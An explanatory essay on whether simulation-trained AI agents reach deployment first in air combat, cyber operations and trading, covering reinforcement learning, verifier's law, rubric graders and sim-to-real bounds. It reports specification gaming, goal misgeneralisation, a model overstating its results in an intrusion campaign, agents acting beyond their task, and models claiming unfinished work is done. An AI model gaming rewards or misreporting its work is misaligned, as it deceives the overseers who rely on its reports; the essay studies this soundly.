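# Simulation-trained AI agents in combat, cyber operations and trading: whether they reach deployment first, and what fails first

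## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A simulation-trained agent is an AI system that learned to choose its actions mainly by trial and error in an artificial environment, such as a flight simulator, a mock computer network or a replayed stock market. A recurring argument in AI safety is that such agents will take over real work in a predictable order: first air combat, network attack and defence, and trading, because performance can be scored automatically and practice takes few resources, and later work whose success depends on contested human values. If that order holds, the first serious failures of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) will also occur in the early domains.

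A task is crisp if anyone can score the result quickly, cheaply and with little dispute, and fuzzy if judging the result is slow, expensive or contested. Air combat is crisp, at least in the simulator. An agent learning it flies a mock fight in software, finds out at once who shot down whom, and starts again, and a crash does no damage. Learning to advise a family on whether an elderly parent should move into care is fuzzy. The family may not know for years whether the advice was good, its members may never agree, and nobody can rerun the parent's last years with the other choice.

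### How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning is the standard method of training by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The rule it uses to turn observations into actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The simulator is the program that stands in for the world and computes each new state. One complete run, such as a single dogfight, is called an episode. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

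What the agent maximises is usually the discounted return of an episode:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the designer of a toy dogfight gives 2 points for each step the agent spends behind its opponent and 10 points for winning, which ends the episode. Set γ to 0.9. An agent that earns nothing at step 0, gets behind its opponent at step 1 and wins at step 2 has a return of

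$$G = 0 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.9$$

If the agent gets behind its opponent and stays there, its return exceeds 9.9 after eight steps and, with no time limit, climbs towards 18. An agent that maximises G will therefore follow its opponent forever and never win a fight.

The toy agent is engaged in specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The learning algorithm is working as it should, and the fault lies in the task as the designer wrote it down. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about 60 cases. In one that resembles the toy dogfighter's, designers rewarded a boat-racing agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled the same blocks instead of finishing the race. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so a simulated robot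 that exploited faulty physics to hook its legs together and slide along the floor is also a case. More training may not solve the problem, since they warn that a stronger learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designer wrote the reward correctly. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions, while its skills carry over. This can happen because nothing in training forced the agent to tell the two goals apart.

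*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The formal definition of the failure has two parts: the agent earns little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour is still better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a policy without one. The second part distinguishes goal misgeneralization from incompetence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues think goal misgeneralization is the more dangerous of the two, because a capable agent with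 the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that blunders.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied in other ways, but the coin's position had been fixed, so this remedy depends on the designer knowing which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a related result from small grid worlds. Domain randomisation, which trains an agent across many random variants of its simulator, still produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that concentrate on the variants where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though not perfect.

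### Narrow policies and general models

The term "agent" is used for two very different kinds of system. A narrow policy is trained from scratch for one task. A dogfighting policy of this kind receives only numbers and has no concept of a war, an instructor or a simulator. A general-model agent is a large language model that developers have given tools, such as a command line, and trained further on scored tasks. It starts each task with broad knowledge, including knowledge of tests, graders and the people who read its reports.

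Narrow policies and general-model agents fail in different ways. Outside familiar conditions, a narrow policy tends to act ineffectively or repeat a habit that no longer works, like the CoinRun agent running for the wall. It may exploit a bug in its simulator, but only if it finds the bug by chance. A general-model agent can reason about how someone will judge its work, and it can also misdescribe that work. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an article by the AI security testing company Irregular, discusses a state-backed intrusion campaign in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the work. Claude regularly overstated what it had achieved, and the human operators had to check its claims. General models can also act well outside their assigned task. According to the critical essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the hacking attacks on the AI company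 Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came out of experiments OpenAI ran with language-model agents.

Broader knowledge does not correct an agent's wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why, using the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model reduces the agent's mistakes, but if the second is biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching bad outcomes.

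### What "deployed" means

People use "deployed" for anything from a single test flight to software that nobody watches. A deployment ladder with four stages keeps the cases apart:

1. success in simulation;
2. a supervised trial on the real system;
3. routine use, with a human approving consequential acts;
4. routine use without that approval.

Military planners have made a similar distinction. A 2011 US Defense Department document on ground-based weapons gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one (cited in Omohundro, 2013, *Autonomous systems are imminent*).

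Real cases can span more than one stage. In the campaign that Irregular describes, people set the objectives and checked the findings, while the model carried out the many steps in between without anyone approving each one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes overseers who lose the skill to check a machine's choices and end up approving them as a formality. A system overseen this way has moved from the third stage to the fourth, even though its official procedure has not changed.

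A system can reach the fourth stage without having learned anything. High-frequency trading programs and missile defences are the usual examples of machines that act too fast for human approval, but Omohundro noted in 2013 that most systems at the time behaved in pre-programmed ways. The use of these machines is good evidence that operators will give up approval in exchange for speed, though not that training in simulation produces agents fit for the job.

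### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Clear score: success in air combat, cyber operations and trading is quick and cheap to measure, with little dispute.
2. Cheap simulation: an agent can practise these tasks in software as often as its developers like, at little cost and without harm.
3. Tolerable transfer: enough of the skill survives the move from the simulator to the real system.
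4. Willing operator: somebody with access to the real system gains enough from speed or scale to accept the risk.
5. Therefore simulation-trained agents reach routine use in these domains before agents reach it in fuzzy work.
6. Therefore the first serious failures will be of a characteristic kind: specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, and runaway interaction between competing agents.

The premise that these tasks have a clear score may be the weakest, although it looks the safest. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* observes that machine learning has often advanced most where designers could easily find a good-enough proxy for what they wanted, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states as a rule that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. But a proxy that is good enough for a benchmark may be a poor one for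 a war. A simulator can count hits, but the count doesn't show whether the pilot should have fired at all, and a year's trading profit may hide a risk that has not yet caused losses. The premise would be weakened if operators keep rewriting the score after seeing what their agents did with it, or if agents with excellent scores leave their operators worse off.

Two findings would count against the idea that cheap simulation leads to early deployment. One is that a simulator faithful enough to be useful costs about as much as practice on the real thing. The other is that the most capable agents in these domains got their skill elsewhere, chiefly from the text their developers used to train a general model. In either case, agents could still be deployed early, but for a different reason, and their early deployment would not help predict which domain comes next.

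Tolerable transfer fails if agents that beat everyone in the simulator stall for years in supervised trials. The sim-to-real gap is the performance an agent loses when it moves from the simulator to the real system. In combat, cyber operations and trading, the real system includes opponents who will look for whatever the simulator left out.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an arithmetic reason to expect a willing operator. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the decision's speed while the overseer stays, and rivals without one will be faster. The essay also lists constraints on deployment, including regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that many copies of one system will fail together. Capable agents that sit unused, or that still need a human signature years after their trials,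 would show that these constraints are working. But the premise requires only one willing operator, and in cyber operations that operator may be a criminal or a hostile state with no regulator to satisfy.

It would count against the predicted order if agents reached unsupervised everyday use in fuzzy work first. Chatbots that give personal advice with nobody approving each reply are the obvious candidate. The prediction about failures would be weakened if the first serious harms came from ordinary software faults or deliberate misuse. The campaign that Irregular describes is already some evidence of misuse, because apart from the overstated reports, the problem was that a model did what its operators wanted.

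### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of the argument are more than sixty years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a push-button war. He reasoned that nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would have changed in the meantime. The machine would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Wiener thus described both training in simulation and the danger of a misspecified goal in one paragraph, though he turned to simulation because it was necessary, not because it was cheap. He also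 saw that human control may come too late when a machine acts faster than people can follow.

Later writers focused on speed. Omohundro named high-frequency trading, missile defence and cyber warfare as areas where competition pushes people out of decisions, and expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so". CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) describes militaries racing to build more autonomous drones, missiles and cyberweapons for the same reason.

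The statement closest to the numbered argument came up in an online forum discussion of engineer Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI will arrive as a collection of services. Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, according to *Book Review*, an essay on his *Reframing Superintelligence*, but he hopes that by then AI services will be able to contain it. Forum participants discussed why anyone would prefer an agent in the meantime. Asked for a realistic case in which the delay from consulting a human would create a strong incentive to use one, a participant guessed high-speed stock trading, where programs already acted faster than people could supervise them. Military AI also came up as an especially risky case, where goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio, but reasonable proxies probably exist and no side wants to fall behind.

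The participant offered the Flash Crash of 2010 as possible evidence that opaque, unsupervised systems had already done harm. During the crash, some US shares fell to as little as one cent and rebounded within minutes. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because regulators called unsupervised high-frequency programs a contributing factor, few people blame them for the whole event, and some credit them with the quick recovery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless uses the crash as a model for a deadly interaction that could occur between opposing autonomous weapons.

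Trading drew objections early on. In another forum discussion, a sceptic argued that the fastest trading leaves no time to run a large neural network, and that a truly capable agent would make more money by starting a company than by trading shares. One reply to the point about speed was that a slow learned system could tune, or even design, the fast, simple programs that place the orders. In 2024 Hall asked in *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, whether a tiny change in market prices, through bad luck or malice, could flip a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

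Irregular now makes a stronger version of the claim about cyber operations. It calls the field "the proving ground for autonomy" and expects the same pattern to spread to finance and industrial systems. The company sells this kind of testing, so it has a stake in the claim. Its evidence is a campaign in which the agent was a general-purpose model using ordinary security tools, so it fits the numbered argument only in part. The campaign supports the points about a willing operator and a clear score, though the scoring needed some human checking. It lends little support to the idea that agents are deployed first in a domain because simulation there is cheap.

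## How a clear score and cheap simulation produce skill

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, because a single trial reveals very little. The training loop itself is simple. The agent plays an episode, the simulator scores it, the training algorithm adjusts the policy, and the agent plays again. One of the oldest adjustment rules, REINFORCE, goes through the actions of the episode and for each one changes every weight θ in the policy's neural network by

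$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, G is the return of the episode, b is a baseline (usually the average return so far), and α is a small number that sets the step size. The policy becomes more likely to repeat what it did if the episode went better than usual, which makes G − b positive, and less likely if it went worse.

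A toy policy makes one decision, whether to turn left or right at the start of a dogfight, and has one weight that controls the odds. At first it picks each side half the time. A win is worth 10 and a loss 0, the average so far is 5, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If the agent turns left and wins, the weight goes up by 0.1 × (10 − 5) × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the chance of a left turn next time from 50% to about 56%.

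The left turn may have had nothing to do with the win; the opponent may have blundered a minute later. REINFORCE in this simple form credits every action in a winning episode, good or bad, and the errors cancel out only over many episodes. It takes roughly 10,000 fights to distinguish a manoeuvre that wins 51% of the time from one that wins 50%.

A simulator can supply those fights in seconds. Suppose an engagement lasts five minutes, the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, and the developers run 1,000 copies in parallel. Each copy finishes a fight in 0.3 seconds, so together they produce 12 million scored fights an hour, and the 10,000 fights take three seconds. By contrast, a school that tests a tutoring agent on 1,000 pupils and judges the results after six months gets 2,000 outcomes a year. At that rate, it would need five years to tell a teaching method that works for 51%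 of pupils from one that works for 50%.

More pupils would help only up to a point. An app with a million pupils would collect two million outcomes a year, as many as the simulator produces in ten minutes. But its developers would still wait six months for each round of results, so they could correct the tutor only twice a year. These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the simulator's advantage because simulators usually reach such speeds by omitting parts of what they simulate.

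### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the link between easy checking and easy training the name verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast checking: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
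3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, where a cruder one would only pass or fail them.

When all five hold, training can make many adjustments in a short time, and each one carries a lot of information. A real five-minute dogfight is too slow to meet the second condition, but a simulated one that takes 0.3 seconds meets it. The argument's first two premises, a clear score and cheap simulation, are therefore less independent than they look, because the simulator helps make the score quick to obtain. Wei observes that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition maths problem, and a good set of tests does the same for a coding exercise. Building a flight simulator is the same kind of preparation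 on a much larger scale.

Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. Wei also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with, which weakens this evidence. The rule is plausible because of how training works, but a list of solved benchmarks doesn't show how far AI lags on tasks that are hard to verify.

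The rule applies most directly where the agent practises on the same problem its developers want solved. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to one problem, such as packing hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon, and keeps those that score best. It doesn't matter whether the method would work on another problem. Searching a program for flaws is similar, since any flaw the agent finds while practising is a real one. A dogfighting agent, however, has to beat pilots it has never met in an aircraft it has never flown, so a high practice score can only help predict whether it will succeed.

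### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The alignment researcher Jan Leike drew a related distinction in 2024, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts it and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. In the paper, a task is crisp if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, and fuzzy if they may reasonably disagree. Leike puts most alignment research towards the fuzzy end, because evaluating it takes research taste. The paper's definition of a crisp task sets no limit on time or money, so a ten-year drug trial with an agreed measure of success would count, though no agent could practise on it. The argument about simulation depends on a narrower sense, in which the score is also quick and cheap to obtain.

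Roughly rated against Wei's five conditions, the early domains turn out to be quite unlike one another:

| Task | Objective truth | Fast checking | Checking at scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-combat manoeuvre | Yes, within the simulator's rules | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | Mostly | Yes: position, damage, time |
| Finding software flaws | Mostly; people dispute severity | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
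| Network defence | Partly; security competes with convenience | Only in simulation | Only in simulation | No, on a real network | Partly |
| Trade execution (filling a large order at a good price) | Mostly | Yes | Yes, on replayed data | No | Yes |
| Tutoring | Partly; test marks are only part of the aim | No | Only with many pupils | No | Partly |
| Policy advice | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

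Only the air-combat manoeuvre comes close to passing every test, because the simulator's designers decided in advance what counts as winning. The two cyber tasks differ in how easily success can be judged. An input that crashes a program clearly reveals a flaw, but a quiet network may mean that the defence works, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is still hiding. Trade execution is scored in money, but random price movements can affect the score much more than the agent does.

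### Practice partners from nowhere

Besides a clear score and a fast simulator, a dogfighting agent needs an opponent. If its developers write a fixed one, the agent stops improving soon after learning to beat that opponent. An expert opponent is no better at the start, because a beginner that loses every fight gets the same score whatever it does. The return minus the baseline, G − b, is then always zero, so the policy never changes.

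Self-play solves both problems by training the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. At first, two equally bad policies meet and each wins about half the time. This win rate is close to the most informative possible, because the outcome of each game is so hard to predict. When one copy stumbles on a useful turn, it wins more often, and training reinforces the turn. The next opponent is a copy of the improved policy, so the turn alone no longer wins and the agent has to find a counter to it. The opponent improves as fast as the agent does, and training needs no recordings of human experts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017, starting from random play and the rules.

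An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it may learn paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again. Developers therefore also train it against a pool of older versions and other agents, so that it doesn't forget how to beat them. Even then, the agent has faced only opponents that its own training produced, and it may have high exploitability, meaning that an opponent suited to beating it does far better than it could against perfect play.

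Self-play works because the rules of the game determine who won. Two copies of an AI policy adviser arguing over a pension reform could raise better and better objections, but somebody would still have to judge which copy gave the better advice, which was the original difficulty. Alignment researchers have proposed a similar method, called debate, with a human or a weaker model as the judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate will be enough for the hardest tasks, because it offers no good way to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. An AI tutor has no natural opponent. A developer could train it on simulated pupils, but it would learn whatever makes a simulated pupil score well, and somebody would have to check whether the same teaching works on real children.

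### What "hard to verify" covers

The premise looks sound so far. Simulation gives agents in combat, cyber operations and trading millions of scored episodes and a supply of opponents, while work that is hard to score has neither. But people call a task hard to verify for several different reasons, and some of these are much smaller obstacles than others.

Some tasks can be checked, but only at great expense. A laboratory can test whether a new material conducts heat as predicted, and an expert can review a long piece of software. Cheaper laboratories, better simulators or a budget of a few billion dollars would make it possible to train AI on many such tasks, and a wealthy AI company may pay the current price rather than wait for it to fall.

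Other tasks take a long time to score. In Wei's example, anyone can quickly invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but it takes years to learn whether it is good for people. Developers can avoid the wait by training on old questions whose outcomes they know, as long as the model has not read about them. When results are noisy, as with a trading strategy that made money in one good year, more cases help if conditions stay the same long enough to collect them.

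More money or time won't settle a disagreement about what a task should achieve. If two people want different things from a pension system, no amount of data will make them agree that a reform succeeded.

People consistently judge other tasks wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks and separate them from easy-to-supervise ones, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, where people judge well without being able to state the rule. Feedback from a consistently biased judge can do harm. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge approves of, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those the judge is least likely to notice.

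Finally, some checks are too dangerous to run, such as putting an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Wiener's push-button war is another example. It also shows why we shouldn't treat a whole domain as easy to score, because a single dogfight is easy to score in simulation but the war it belongs to is not.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly sorts research by how hard it is to evaluate. "Number-go-up" work is the easiest, because it is judged by whether a clear metric improved. Normal science is somewhat harder to evaluate, and conceptual research is harder still, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. But humanity has a good record of judging normal science, so it is still feasible to train AI to do a great deal of work that lacks an automatic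 score.

Whether a task looks verifiable also depends on how good the models are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models released over three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models were so far from a correct answer that an automatic check would have had nothing to score, and the task would have seemed unverifiable. A finer measure than "useful or not" showed that what looked like a sudden new ability was a steady trend that had been visible for years. This is only one task, but it suggests one reason people may underrate progress on fuzzy work until it is nearly complete.

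### Are models improving at fuzzy work?

The best recent evidence is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish work that takes a person about a working week. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

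One of those tasks was to design a new test of what AI systems can do, which METR's researchers would judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and that newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs clearly useful. The models did worse than people on another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

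AI is therefore improving at fuzzy work, though nobody can say how fast. METR has only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal points out, and a step from "below" to "borderline" can't be converted into a doubling time.

Time horizons need careful reading even for checkable tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty in human working times. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because accounting for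 failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

Agents also perform worse on ordinary work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Faisal also cites the author Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher.

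The 75% failure rate seems to conflict with a simple reading of verifier's law, because coding is supposed to be the clearest example of a crisp task. The inference tasks may be harder. But tests also capture only part of what an engineer wants from a large piece of software, and Bowkis and colleagues note that work that appears crisp often contains many judgement calls about details. If so, real programming is fuzzier than the coding exercises models train on. Defending a real network may likewise be fuzzier than defending a mock one.

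### Graders and rubrics

If no automatic score exists, developers can try to make one. A model grader is a language model that reads an answer and returns a score. To make the score less arbitrary, developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain, and use the weighted share of items that the answer meets as the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

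Here w_i is the weight of item i, and c_i is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if not. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about current medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that recommends urgent care and uses plain language, but doesn't ask about medication, gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. Medicine has been an early testing ground for this kind of training because doctors can write the items.

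Scoring a fuzzy task with a rubric meets three of Wei's five conditions, because the check is fast, runs at any scale and returns a graded score. An AI tutor or adviser can then train on millions of answers without waiting years to see how a pupil turns out. This is the most serious challenge to the predicted order of deployment, because rubrics provide for fuzzy tasks part of what simulation provides for air combat.

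The remaining two conditions, objective truth and low noise, depend on whether the rubric and the grader are right, and training will reinforce behavior that exploits their errors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. A grader that accepts such claims rewards them. The grader may also miss the same mistakes as the model it grades, particularly if both come from the same developer. Bowkis and colleagues raise this worry about AI-written research, because agents that share weights and data make more similar mistakes than different people do.

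Developers can also train AI on tasks with a clear score and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks that progress on tasks that can't be checked must come from this carry-over or from weaker methods such as imitation, and he is not confident that it will work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024. However, it mostly measures programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's results are consistent with some carry-over, but can't separate it from the effect of better graders.

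Of the two fuzzy tasks in the table, tutoring is better suited to these methods. Much of its difficulty comes from delayed and noisy feedback, and teachers agree on enough to write a usable rubric for a lesson on fractions. A trade union and an employers' federation would write different rubrics for advice on pension reform, and a model could score full marks on either one while the other side thought its advice was terrible.

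## From simulator to real world, against an opponent

Practice in a simulator is useful only if the skill transfers to the real world, and every simulator leaves things out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) catalogues what robot simulators omit. Few model the battery, for example. A real motor weakens as its battery drains and ages, so a policy trained to fly at the machine's limits will sometimes command more thrust than the motor can supply. Real motors also respond with a delay, messages get lost, and a safety system may stop the robot at a virtual wall that didn't exist in training. Simulators in other fields have gaps too. A replay of old market prices, for instance, omits the effect of the agent's own orders.

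Training can make these errors more harmful. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together was exploiting one, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting such errors. An engineer who trains 100 policies and keeps the one with the best simulated score is therefore likely to pick one whose score overstates how well it will do in the real world.

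A simulator can be wrong in many ways and still be useful, as long as policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Engineers can check this by scoring several policies in both and calculating the correlation between the scores. The closer it is to 1, the more they can expect improvements made in simulation to carry over. If it is close to 0, they have to try every change on the real machine, which makes practice expensive.

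*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the sim-to-real gap in network defence into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers the differences between the mock network and the real one, including its machines, ordinary users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into a game that an agent can play. On a real network, hundreds of processes run at once without a common clock, whereas in the game the agent acts in turns, may see only one or two facts about each machine, and receives a single number as its reward. Training on a perfect copy of the network would therefore close only the virtualisation gap. The paper bases this division on the experience of 25 specialists at a workshop, not on measurement.

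### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's expected return can differ between a simulator and the real system. It assumes that the two have the same states and actions but differ slightly in their rewards and in the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

The reward error, e_R, is the largest difference between the simulated and the real reward for any action in any state. The transition error, e_P, is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probabilities of the next state, also for any action in any state. The difference for one action is the sum of the differences in probability for each possible next state, ignoring their signs. For example, if a simulated drone is certain to stay in the air for the next step, but the real one has a 1% chance of crashing, the probabilities of staying up and of crashing are each off by 0.01,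 so e_P is at least 0.02.

If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the lemma, as stated in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), gives

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

V is the policy's expected return and γ is the discount factor. The first term adds up the reward errors over the length of the task, which is effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second term is larger because a wrong transition can lose the policy all the reward it would have collected later. At each step, the chance of landing in the wrong state is at most e_P/2. The factor 1 − γ is squared because a longer task gives the policy both more chances to go wrong and more reward to lose each time.

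With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and e_R = 0, the highest possible return is 100. If e_P is 0.001, the lemma guarantees that the real return is within about 5 points of the simulated one. If e_P is 0.02, as for the drone, the bound is 99 points, which is useless as a guarantee. In a shorter task, with γ = 0.9, the same e_P gives a bound of only 0.9 points out of a possible 10. A simulator accurate enough for a brief manoeuvre may therefore provide no useful guarantee for a long engagement.

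The lemma is also too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof counts the same probability going astray again and again, as if a drone that had already crashed could crash a second time. They track how much the simulated and real futures still overlap after each step. With R_max = 1 and e_R = 0, this gives

$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)}$$

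The limit falls only slightly, to 4.7, for an e_P of 0.001, but it falls from 99 to 50 for an e_P of 0.02. No general formula can give a lower limit, because the drone reaches this one. If it earns 1 point for every step in the air and nothing after a crash, its return is 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

These limits apply to a policy chosen in advance. Developers usually want to know how far the policy that is best in the simulator falls short, in reality, of the one that would have been best there. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the limit for a policy chosen in advance, which brings the limit back to 99.5 points out of 100 when e_P is 0.02.

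Transfer can still succeed, because a policy may never visit the states where the simulator is wrong, or may correct its course when something unexpected happens. But a simulator that is 99% accurate doesn't guarantee success in a long task, and the lemma doesn't cover events that are missing from the simulator.

### What it costs to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and correct the simulator, which engineers call system identification. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested its value on a pendulum that a policy had to control. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator whose mass and length the learner did not know. Policies trained on a wrong guess about the pendulum scored about −771, where closer to zero is better. Five trial runs to estimate its mass and length raised the score to about −420,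 and ten raised it to −344, but another 40 added almost nothing.

This was close to the best case for measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge. The two pendulums obeyed the same equations, and only two numbers were unknown. In a real machine, much of the error comes from friction, slack and delays that the equations leave out, so estimating mass or length won't correct it. Measurement also takes time on the real system. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), particle accelerator operators must fit it into scarce beam time, and the machine then drifts with temperature and radiation damage while the simulator stays the same.

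When the simulator's equations themselves are wrong, engineers can use real data to learn a correction. The best-known success is Swift, the racing drone in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues' *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The researchers trained a policy in simulation, recorded a small amount of real flight on the race track, and used the recordings to model errors in the simulator's physics and in the drone's estimate of its own position. They added these error models to the simulator and continued training there. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But the corrections depended on the particular track, drone and sensors, and a change in lighting could make the system fail.

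In domain randomisation, developers vary the simulator's masses, friction, delays and other properties instead of measuring the real system precisely. A policy that works in every version of the simulator should also work in reality, if reality resembles one of them.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that domain randomisation can work without any real data. They compared the randomised policy with the best possible policy for the real system over a task of H steps. If the family of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the gap in reward grows roughly with the square root of H. Ignoring constants, the randomised policy then loses 100 steps' worth of reward on a task of 10,000 steps.

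The proof has three important conditions. First, the real system has to be one of the simulated versions. Second, the policy needs memory so that it can use its first steps to work out which version it is in and then act accordingly. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives examples of systems that no single linear controller without memory can keep stable, although one with a short memory can. Third, the policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, so that it can recover from its mistakes. Chen and colleagues found a case where this condition fails and the loss grows in proportion to H, which is about as bad as possible.

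The ability to recover from mistakes is the condition that combat, cyber operations and trading are most likely to violate. A pilot can't undo being shot down, and a bankrupt fund can't keep trading to recover its losses, so a policy that needs to make a few mistakes to identify its environment may fail permanently before it can adapt.

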